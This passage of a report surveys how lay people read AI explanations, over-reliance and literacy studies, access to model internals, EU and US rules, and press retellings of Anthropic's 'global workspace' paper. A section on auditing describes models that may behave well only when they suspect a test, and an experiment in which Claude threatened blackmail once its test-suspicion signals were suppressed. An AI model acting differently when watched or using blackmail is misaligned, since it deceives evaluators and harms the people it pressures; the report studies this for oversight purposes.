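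Four of the eleven participants found the age problem. Three found that the data included education twice, in different forms, and only one found that several job categories were duplicates. In that exercise and a survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available or because they produced charts at all. Participants leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants did this less. The charts were not enough to expose the flaws, but because everyone in the exercise used a tool, we can't tell whether the charts made anyone's judgement worse.

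In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 lay readers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in red to indicate their importance to a model. The readers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings. The shading was random, so any influence on the ratings other than colour was a distortion.

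Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger patch of red. They gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to emotionally charged words. Some gave their own view instead of the model's supposed view. One participant doubted that a full stop could matter and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". The effect of word length reappeared in a German study and in another that used scores from a real model.

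### Why mechanisms feel clearer than they are

People tend to believe they can explain how something works in more depth than they can, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments, published in 2002, in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. Participants overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

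People can overestimate how well they understand a mechanism, which is a problem for any effort to explain mechanisms to the public. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one reason is that people asked how a thing works may instead answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily make this mistake. Explanations of AI systems can also make people overestimate their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

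Irrelevant detail can make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to judge short explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were sound and others circular, and some included a remark about brain scans that added nothing to the logic. The remark made explanations more satisfying to non-experts, especially the circular ones. It had a similar effect on students taking a neuroscience course, but not on experts.

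The effect of words has held up better than the related claim that pictures of brains persuade people. In experiments published in 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues found that such pictures had little or no effect. Emily Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2016 that irrelevant detail from a more basic science also makes explanations in other fields more appealing, so the appeal may come from any reference to a deeper level. A statement such as "Layer 20 represents deception" makes that kind of reference and could plausibly make a weak account of a model's behaviour more convincing, but these experiments did not test that.

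### When the explanation comes from a chatbot

In recent studies, people see language models' answers, which usually come with fluent explanations. In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 after accepting a wrong answer and 5.97 after accepting a right one. The difference means little with so few cases, but their confidence clearly gave no warning of error. Participants said the explanations were important for judging whether an answer was reliable.

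*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, which is the pattern in the second row of the table. Providing sources worked better because it made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how well experienced tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. The AI gave its verdict alone or with highlighted text, written reasoning or both. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions were wrong significantly more often than people who worked without them. Knowing the subject helped, but when the AI gave only its verdict, tutors were still wrong on 66% of these questions, compared with 75.5% for the online participants. The tutors also did better when the AI highlighted text, with or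 without reasoning, but the two groups did not differ significantly when it gave reasoning alone.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also cites more hopeful research, which treats checking an explanation as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and finds that explanations that are easy to understand reduce over-reliance. More people will check the AI's reasoning if that takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. This could also explain why sources help, since a reader can open one and look.

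*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) examined people facing cyberattacks on an AI system at home. Some of them avoided false alarms by correctly reading a chart. But they often misinterpreted a gauge meant to help with the same diagnosis.

### Teaching people how models work

A teacher could explain the model once instead of explaining each answer, and hope that people then judge its answers better. Two studies of school students came to different conclusions about whether this works.

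Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text, which students read for about four minutes, explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. The control group read only a short introduction. Everyone then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use its answer. Four of the solutions were wrong, some visibly. One gave a child's age as 6, although the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 and 14.

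Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group. This difference was not significant, and the sample was so small that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. They rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference. The gap between how often they accepted right answers and wrong ones was therefore about 14 points, compared with 25 in the control group. Yet these students reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

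The text may have created a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because an aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but that acceptance did fall a little, and the study was too small to rule out a real reduction. The timing data also fit a general reluctance to accept answers. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so longer deliberation was associated with more rejections but not clearly with better judgement.

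*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a two-hour workshop in a French school. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong, and students practised assessing answers and revising prompts. Two days later, students aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The analysis covered 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

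| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop students were also better at telling good answers from poor ones. Their ratings of the answers depended more on whether the prompt was complete, which largely determined the quality of the answer. The evidence that they got better at spotting incomplete prompts is weaker. They accepted fewer incomplete prompts, but the groups did not differ significantly on a combined measure of how well students distinguished complete from incomplete prompts.

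The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may already have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. Either problem could matter when the final scores differ by one point. The difference in follow-up questions is more convincing because it is larger.

The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they differ in most respects, including the students' ages, the length of the lesson and what students could do when they doubted an answer. The Estonian students could only accept a screenshot or solve the puzzle themselves. The French students could rewrite a prompt or ask again, and had practised both. Another result from Clerc and colleagues suggests that this last difference matters. When students without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers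 scored about four points out of 20 lower than when they kept it, but workshop students' scores showed no such drop. Distrust seems to help students who know how to act on it, and to make others miss some good answers.

Length alone doesn't explain the results, since Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and neglect of good advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that training in AI literacy and prompting made a chatbot less likely to repeat users' wrong rankings, but users' errors still carried over into its advice. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

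These lessons all combine an explanation of how the model works with advice on using it, so they give little reason to think that the explanation alone improves judgement.

### Do the findings apply to mechanistic results?

Participants in the experiments above never saw a feature, a patched activation or an NLA's description. Lincroft and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other methods, mostly ones that score the importance of inputs, and often from systems other than language models.

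There are good reasons to expect the same problems from mechanistic explanations. Saliency maps could look right even when the network had learned nothing, and people have found patterns in random directions inside a language model about as often as in its real coordinates. An NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Mechanistic results are also harder for readers to check. Anyone can open a source or redo a sum, but someone who reads that a model "suspects a test" at some token has no easy way to find out whether that is true. If explanations reduce over-reliance mainly by making checks easy, a fluent description of an activation could raise trust without reducing over-reliance.

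The best argument that mechanistic explanations improve judgement is that they let people intervene on the model. A person can only look at a saliency map, but someone who patches a cell can see whether the answer changes. This tests one claim about the model and may also test the person's own understanding, much as writing an explanation did in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. Several philosophy students in the logit lens workshop came away less confident that they could explain language models. Seeing inside a model can also reduce trust, as it did for users of the 2024 dashboard who discovered biased answers.

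Most over-reliance studies measure whether someone accepts a particular answer. Many mechanistic findings are about the model itself, such as whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, so a member of the public has no answer to accept or reject. The comparable mistake would be to believe a false claim about the model or to apply a true one too widely. Acceptance rates for puzzle solutions don't directly measure either mistake.

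The older findings probably apply to readings that people only look at, such as feature labels and NLA descriptions. They apply less well to experiments that people run themselves, although PatchLens users still rated their understanding above their test accuracy on most topics. Researchers could test this directly by giving non-specialists accurate and inaccurate descriptions of a model's internal states and measuring how much more often they believed the accurate ones. The researchers would first need a model whose internal states they knew well enough to tell which descriptions were accurate.

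### Remedies that researchers have tested

Changing the display can correct specific misreadings. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the red shading with bars, which gave every word the same drawing area, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. They also adjusted the shades to cancel the distortions they expected. This stopped ratings from drifting over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

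General warnings have not worked well. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, the German research centre TRR 318 summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the task. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

More specific advice has done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which over-reliance fell after people read a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, which told them when to doubt it. They also cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) as evidence that reminders to verify a model's answers reduce both over-reliance and neglect of good advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that people are also less likely to accept a wrong answer if the AI begins it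 with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

Another approach makes people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so user satisfaction would have been a poor basis for choosing among them. Paying people for correct answers has helped less. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people advised by a model that was usually wrong got 9% of questions right. Payment raised this to 16%, still below the 27% that people got right without the AI.

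PatchLens places caveats about mechanistic results beside the results it displays, but everyone who used it saw the same explanations, so the study can't show whether the placement helped. A fair test would show one group the caveat next to the patched answer and another group the same words on an opening screen, then ask both groups what the patch had established.

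## Who would gain from simpler access, and what stands in their way

A clear display with a caveat beside it helps only if it answers a question the reader has. People outside the field want to know whether to trust an answer, why a bank refused them, or whether a company's claim about its model is true, and few wonder what a model represents at layer 20. Some of their questions can be answered without examining the model's internals, but others probably can't, and the people asking those rarely have the access they need.

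| Who is asking | Typical question | What would answer it | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday users | Is this chatbot flattering or misleading me? | A reading that people have checked against the chatbot's behaviour | Only as prototypes on open models |
| People subject to an automated decision | What would have changed the outcome? | The smallest change to the application that reverses it | Yes, for whoever runs the system |
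| Doctors | Is the model responding to the disease or to something incidental? | Tests on altered images, sometimes an internal check | Partly |
| Scientists | Has the model learned something we don't know? | An internal pattern that an experiment then confirms | In a few reported cases |
| Journalists | Is a company's claim about its model true? | An independent repeat on the same model | For open models only |
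| Outside auditors | Would the model behave this well if it didn't suspect a test? | An intervention on that model's internals | Mostly in developers' own studies |
| Regulators and legislators | Does the system meet the rules, and what can the rules demand? | Tests with known error rates | Rarely, for readings of internals |
| Teachers and students | How does a model get from a prompt to the next word? | A demonstration on any real model | Yes |

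### What a refused applicant needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a lender gives each application a score and lends at 60 points or more:

score = 40 + income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has been in the same job for two years scores 40 + 30 − 24 + 6 = 52, and the lender refuses. The score would have been 60 if the applicant had owed €4,000 less, earned €8,000 more, or been in the job two years and eight months longer. These are counterfactual explanations, and the applicant can act on the first by paying off €4,000 of the debt.

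Real scoring models are more complicated, but the method is the same. The lender changes the application and runs the model again, looking for the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval, without needing to examine the model's activations. Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, for instance how much debt counts as equal to a year in a job, and this choice affects which advice the applicant gets. If the lender uses a language model whose answers vary, it has to run each version of the application several times.

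A diagram of the model's features would help the applicant less, even if every label were right. It might show that a feature for "financial strain" pushed the model towards refusal. The applicant still wouldn't know whether owing €4,000 less would have changed the decision, and the quickest way to find out would be to run the application through the model again with the smaller debt.

Counterfactuals also have limits. Some are useless because they describe a change the applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger. Others mislead because one change causes another. For example, an applicant might pay off the debt with savings that the model also counts. And the lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

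A counterfactual also doesn't show that the rule is fair. If a model infers ethnicity from a surname, a street and a school together, changing any one of them may leave the refusal in place. An investigator could look for ethnicity in the model's activations, edit that pattern and compare the decisions, much as users of the 2024 dashboard changed what a chatbot had inferred about their social class. So internals may matter in a lending case after all, but to someone investigating the lender's decisions in general rather than to a single applicant. That investigator would need access to the model.

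### What a tester cannot change from outside

Changing the input works much less well when the suspected cause of a model's behaviour is that it recognises a test. An auditor who sees a model refrain from blackmail can make the scenario more realistic and try again. If the model still refrains, it may be well-behaved, or it may have recognised the new scenario as a test too, and no rewording can rule that out.

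Anthropic's researchers could suppress Claude's internal signs of suspecting a test, and when they did, Claude threatened blackmail in some runs. Neither that experiment nor an NLA description of unspoken test awareness is conclusive, but both give evidence about whether a model suspects a test, which the transcript may never mention.

Looking inside a model is worthwhile mainly when the suspected cause of a behaviour is in the model itself and the behaviour would happen in real use, where no auditor is watching, as in the blackmail case. It is less worthwhile in the loan case, because the cause is in the application, where the lender can change it, and everyone can see the outcome.

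### Users, doctors, reporters and classrooms

Everyday users come somewhere in between. They can often judge a chatbot by talking to it, but some faults appear only in particular conversations. Karny and colleagues give the example of an instruction to "be supportive", which might produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea. They cite Character.AI's report of more than 20 million monthly users, who have created over 2.7 million chatbots. With that many users, a warning before the first conversation would be valuable, but the researchers' measures of sycophancy and hallucination were too weak to provide a reliable one. Only a company that runs the model can show users such a warning, so an easier research tool would do little for them unless companies built it into their products.

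A doctor using a model that reads X-rays might worry that it responds to a hospital's marker on the film instead of the lung. The doctor has a good test that needs no access to the model's internals, which is to cover the marker and run the image again. Scientists have more reason to look inside, because they may want to learn what the model has learned. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from the US military's research agency, proposes using interpretability to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data. Researchers who examined a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease have already reported a new class of biomarkers. Unlike most other groups, scientists can also test a suggestion in the laboratory, so a misleading feature label might waste an experiment but need not leave them with a false belief.

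A journalist usually starts from a company's announcement and wants to know if it is true. The best check is for someone independent to repeat the experiment on the same model. Outsiders can't do that for a closed model, which is why Ronge and colleagues used Llama instead. When the model is closed, an outside expert can usually give the journalist only an opinion on the paper.

Outside auditors need access to the exact model that the public uses, and often the freedom to alter it. Regulators can sometimes leave that work to auditors, but they have to know how far to trust the findings. Legislators need to know how often a method is wrong, who could check it and how a company could pass without being safe. They rarely need a finding about a particular model. Researchers can't yet say how often an NLA's claims about a model's reasoning are false, so a law that named the method and set a pass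 mark for it would be premature.

Existing tools serve teachers and students best. A lesson on how a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris doesn't require the strongest model, and an old or small one may be easier to follow. Transformer Explainer and PatchLens already offer such lessons without requiring any code. The remaining problems for this group are mostly about teaching, such as whether students learn what a patch proves.

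### Closed weights, memory and code

Recording a model's activations requires running the model or having someone else run it. Whoever runs it needs the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access to the output. A customer sends text and gets text back, sometimes with probabilities for a few tokens, but doesn't get the activations, regardless of skill or budget.

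Other developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish weights for anyone to download, so the next obstacle is memory. Weights are commonly stored at two bytes each, so a model with 4 billion weights takes 8 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes, slightly more than ten high-end graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Few universities, and even fewer newsrooms or schools, can set aside that much equipment for one project.

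The third obstacle is programming, which is fiddly even for professionals. Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* that each family of models uses different names for its parts, so a script written for GPT-2 fails on Llama. A popular software library also caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments when it changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. The scripts still ran but no longer did what the researchers intended, and a newcomer would have had little chance of noticing.

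Dumas's library gives the parts the same names across more than 50 model variants. It also tests each model as it loads, for instance by checking that an intervention changes the output, and it caught the silent bug on the first day. But its users still have to write Python, and Dumas says the tests are sanity checks that can miss subtler errors.

### What has become cheaper, and for whom

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, removes most of the hardware problem. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can inspect and modify very large open models without hosting copies of their own. An experiment goes through three steps:

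1. The researcher writes a short script with NNsight, a free Python package. The script states which activations to save and which to overwrite.
2. NNsight turns the script into an intervention graph, which is a list of operations and the points in the model where each one applies, and sends it to the service.
3. The service runs the graph on a copy of the model that it already has in memory, spread over many processors, and returns the results.

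NDIF explains that it keeps costs down by sharing one loaded copy of a model among many researchers. A user needs a free key and an ordinary computer. NDIF also runs a training programme with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. In October 2025 it opened a public test version of Workbench, which lets people explore a model with 405 billion learned numbers without writing any code (NDIF, 2025). Script-based access mainly helps researchers who can program but can't afford the machines, while Workbench could help a much wider group, including teachers and reporters.

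Neuronpedia removes the need to program as well, since visitors use its tools through web pages. But Karny and colleagues describe it as a platform for researchers and others with a technical background. That seems fair, because visitors to a page of numbered features have to know which feature to look for and what a strong activation means. They are also limited to models and layers for which someone has already trained an autoencoder or a lens.

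Anyone can also download some of those trained components, such as the NLA for Gemma-3-27B, instead of paying to train them. Researchers at small universities benefit most, since they can spend their budget on experiments. Journalists and patients would seldom download one, but they might benefit if a researcher used it to check a company's claim.

### What stays out of reach in the strongest models

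All these services work on open models. A survey of 184 interpretability studies, reported in *NDIF*, found a 40% gap in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, between the models researchers usually analyse and frontier systems. Open models have improved a great deal, so the gap has probably narrowed. Still, the largest language models NDIF lists, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, date from July 2024 and January 2025.

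Outsiders can test the behaviour of the strongest closed models and read what their developers publish. Unless the developer makes an exception, they can't record or patch activations, or check that a published feature matches its label. They also can't examine the training data or unreleased versions. This matters most for faults peculiar to one model. Studying Llama would not have explained why an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, because the fault was in Anthropic's training data.

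A company could give outsiders access to its model's internals without giving away the weights. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a form of structured access, in which outsiders probe and customise a large model without holding it themselves. A developer could run a similar service for approved auditors. It would have to decide which experiments to permit, because large numbers of activations might help a rival copy the model. The auditors would need some assurance that the model on the server was the one the public was using. Both problems look manageable if access is limited to a few vetted organisations, but much harder if it is extended to the general public.

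### What European law requires companies to explain

The EU's AI Act gives several of these groups a right to information, though seldom about a model's internals. A July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

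| Part of the Act | Who gets the information | What they get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50, chatbots | Users | Notice that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50, generated content | Anyone with software to detect the mark | A machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently 2 August 2026, but see below |
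| Article 75a | The European Commission's AI Office | Access to certain AI systems, and explanations of them | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 77 | Authorities that protect fundamental rights | Existing documentation, in accessible language | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that its transparency duties also cover organisations that put their own brand on a chatbot, and that organisations using AI must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to recognise their emotions. A company can meet these duties even if nobody, including its engineers, knows how the model reaches its answers.

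Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, comes closest to what the refused applicant wants. It lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, seriously affects the person, and in their view harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system, here the lender, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

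An explanation of the system's role would cover whether an employee weighed the score or simply followed it, which the model's activations can't show. The main elements of the decision would presumably include the applicant's debt. But the article doesn't expressly require the lender to say how much lower that debt needed to be for approval, so a lender might comply and still leave out the fact most useful to the applicant.

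The amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, left Article 86 unchanged, so the right seems to have applied since August. But it depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules that classify the listed systems now apply only from 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the uses affected, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A lender could respond to a request today by saying that its system is not yet legally high-risk. It is unclear whether a court would accept that.

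The wait could be longer for some applicants. High-risk systems already in use before the new date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. A lender that kept an old scoring model unchanged might argue from the amended wording that Article 86 never applies to it. Public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030 for the systems they use.

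Regulators have stronger powers than the people affected. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", inspect premises, question staff and appoint independent experts. These powers cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own. Exceptions include some systems that financial institutions provide, so national authorities would usually oversee a bank's own scoring model. In July 2026 Data Protection Report expected most member states to miss the August deadline for setting up those authorities.

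Article 75a doesn't define a good explanation. The AI Office could accept a written account of how a company tested its chatbot, or it could ask for evidence from the model's internals and appoint someone able to judge it. Companies can be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information, so they have a reason to be careful with descriptions whose error rate nobody knows.

### What the US government wants to fund

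The American documents deal with research funding and give nobody a right to an explanation. America's AI Action Plan, released by the White House in July 2025, says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (quoted in Breaking Defense). The plan treats this as an obstacle to using advanced AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It calls for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and AI Forge is the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government also favour interpretable systems when it buys AI.

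DARPA asks for more demanding explanations than the European rules do. It says many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and it wants testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. It also wants automated systems that tailor explanations to users' roles. The agency warns that these systems could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust them too much, so it asks for continuous verification. NLA descriptions have a similar problem. DARPA's intended users are mainly military operators and other government staff, though better methods would presumably help civilian auditors too.

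One of the agenda's research challenges is to find out why an AI agent failed after a long series of steps, using only records of what the agent did and no access to its internals. DARPA evidently doesn't expect to see inside every system the government uses.

AI Forge also promises university researchers access to "frontier-scale compute and models". This could ease the problem of closed weights, but the agenda doesn't specify whether researchers can record and alter activations in companies' strongest models or only see the models' output. The programme was still at an early stage in August 2026, when its page on GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

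## How findings travel from a research paper to the public

Outsiders can't examine the internals of the strongest models, so most of what the public knows about them starts with a developer's own paper. Few people read the paper. Most see a blog post, a video or a news story, each shorter than the last. On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a paper in which it claimed that Claude has a "global workspace", a structure that a prominent theory links to consciousness in people. The company also released a summary, a video, an interactive demonstration and three invited commentaries, and press coverage began the same day. All of this is public, so anyone can compare the retellings with the paper's experiments.

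### Explanation as research work

Some researchers in this field have long treated explanation as part of their job. In *Research Debt* (2017), Chris Olah and Shan Carter compared learning a subject to climbing a mountain that gets taller with every new result and is harder to climb when explanations are poor. *Distillation and pedagogy* quotes their comparison of this added difficulty to technical debt, which programmers build up when they take shortcuts that cause problems later. Olah and Carter's remedy was "distillation", working on an idea until it is easy to understand. They complained that people who wanted to do this had no career path because other researchers didn't see it as a real contribution.

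Olah also founded Distill, an online journal that did count it. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists the essay as one of that year's five papers, alongside research on visualising the features of image networks. Distill also published the "Circuits" work, and its articles often had diagrams that readers could manipulate in a browser. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, whose interpretability papers use a similar format. In the workspace paper, readers can move a cursor over a grid of layers and tokens to see the words at each point.

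But *Research Debt* is about people who want to become researchers. They will eventually learn enough to check what they read, while most readers of a news story won't.

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try out an interpretability finding. Its researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. For about a day, anyone could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with that feature turned up. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Users could see that something had changed without reading a heatmap. But a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge could have produced similar conversations, so users had to take Anthropic's word that the change was inside the model. They also couldn't turn the feature back down to compare the answers.

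### Five properties of a workspace

Global workspace theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. People can usually put such information into words, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* first looks for patterns in Claude with that property. It uses the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word, the pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The paper calls these patterns the J-space and then tests whether they have four other properties that the theory associates with conscious information.

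| Property | One of the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude can report it | Claude picks an item, such as a sport, and researchers swap its pattern for another item's | The new item reached Claude's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
| Claude can call it up on request | Claude works out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting | The lens showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers |
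| Claude reasons with it | Researchers swap an unstated step, such as "spider", in two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Many processes can use it | Researchers make the same swap, such as "China" for "France", in different kinds of question | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap |
| Routine processing does without it | Researchers swap the language of a passage, such as "French" for "Spanish" | Claude named the new language almost every time but went on writing in the old one |

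These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, because other patterns encoding the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived patterns for concepts by a different method and split each one into the part that the J-space can express and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

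They did the same for two-step questions. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space at later layers, that second figure fell to 6%.

The best evidence on routine processing comes from character counting. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width, so something in the model must track their length. While Claude was only continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and altering the patterns for numbers did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties then changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

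In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position across a range of layers. Claude still answered multiple-choice questions and judged sentiment well. When they used the widest range of layers, its score on two-step reasoning fell to near zero, and its summaries and sonnets scored well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Their paper is about access consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995 from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. The researchers also say they have not found the brain's full architecture in Claude, which has no clearly separate modules and no loops that keep information active within a single pass through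 the network.

### What changed on the way

Anthropic's summary for general readers repeats the main disclaimer that the experiments "don't show Claude can have experiences", but it makes the results look tidier than they were. It gives the France example, in which all four answers changed correctly, but not the success rate of 76 in 192. It describes "deleting the J-space entirely", although about 25 patterns are typically active and the researchers removed only ten at a time, leaving in place any that represented words Claude was about to say. It also lists recalling simple facts among the things Claude does without the J-space, but in the paper, answering trivia questions is one of the tasks that suffered badly.

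The wording also changed between the paper, the summary and the video. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens's readings as concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", though they also write about its thoughts. The summary uses the phrase "on its mind". In the video, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*, the company says "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us." That suggests Claude is withholding something, but in the arithmetic test Claude did not mention the sum because the researchers had told it to copy a sentence.

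Axios was careful about the main point, stating near the top of its story that Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, and noting that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. But it also says that Claude plans in "a separate area", which is wrong because the J-space's patterns are spread over the same units that carry everything else. The name "J-space" probably makes this mistake more likely. The story quotes Anthropic's post and video but none of the invited experts, whose commentaries could have corrected the error.

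Some later retellings went further than the paper. Two lawyers, Forrest and Caravello, discussed it on their firm's podcast under the title *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* Even with the question mark, the title raises a possibility that the experiments did not address, since Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these functions are necessary for experience. Dehaene's laboratory announced on its website that the research had found "a strikingly similar divide inside Claude", although one of the commentaries, hosted on the same site, spends several pages on the differences.

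Some retellings preserve or add detail. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that about 93% of a concept's pattern lies outside the J-space, a figure missing from Anthropic's own summary. Hugging Face reproduced a small example on an open model and explained that the research neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

### What the invited experts made of it

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of the theory that Anthropic drew on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". In their view, being conscious of something simply means that information about it has entered the workspace, so a machine could be conscious. Their two conditions are that information is available throughout the system and that the system monitors itself. They conclude that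 Claude meets the first and shows early signs of the second.

Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between Claude and humans. Human working memory holds three or four items, while about 25 J-space patterns are active in Claude at once. Many of these patterns overlap in meaning, though, and a later analysis found about six distinct ideas. Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations. They think it probably lacks any sense of being a continuing self.

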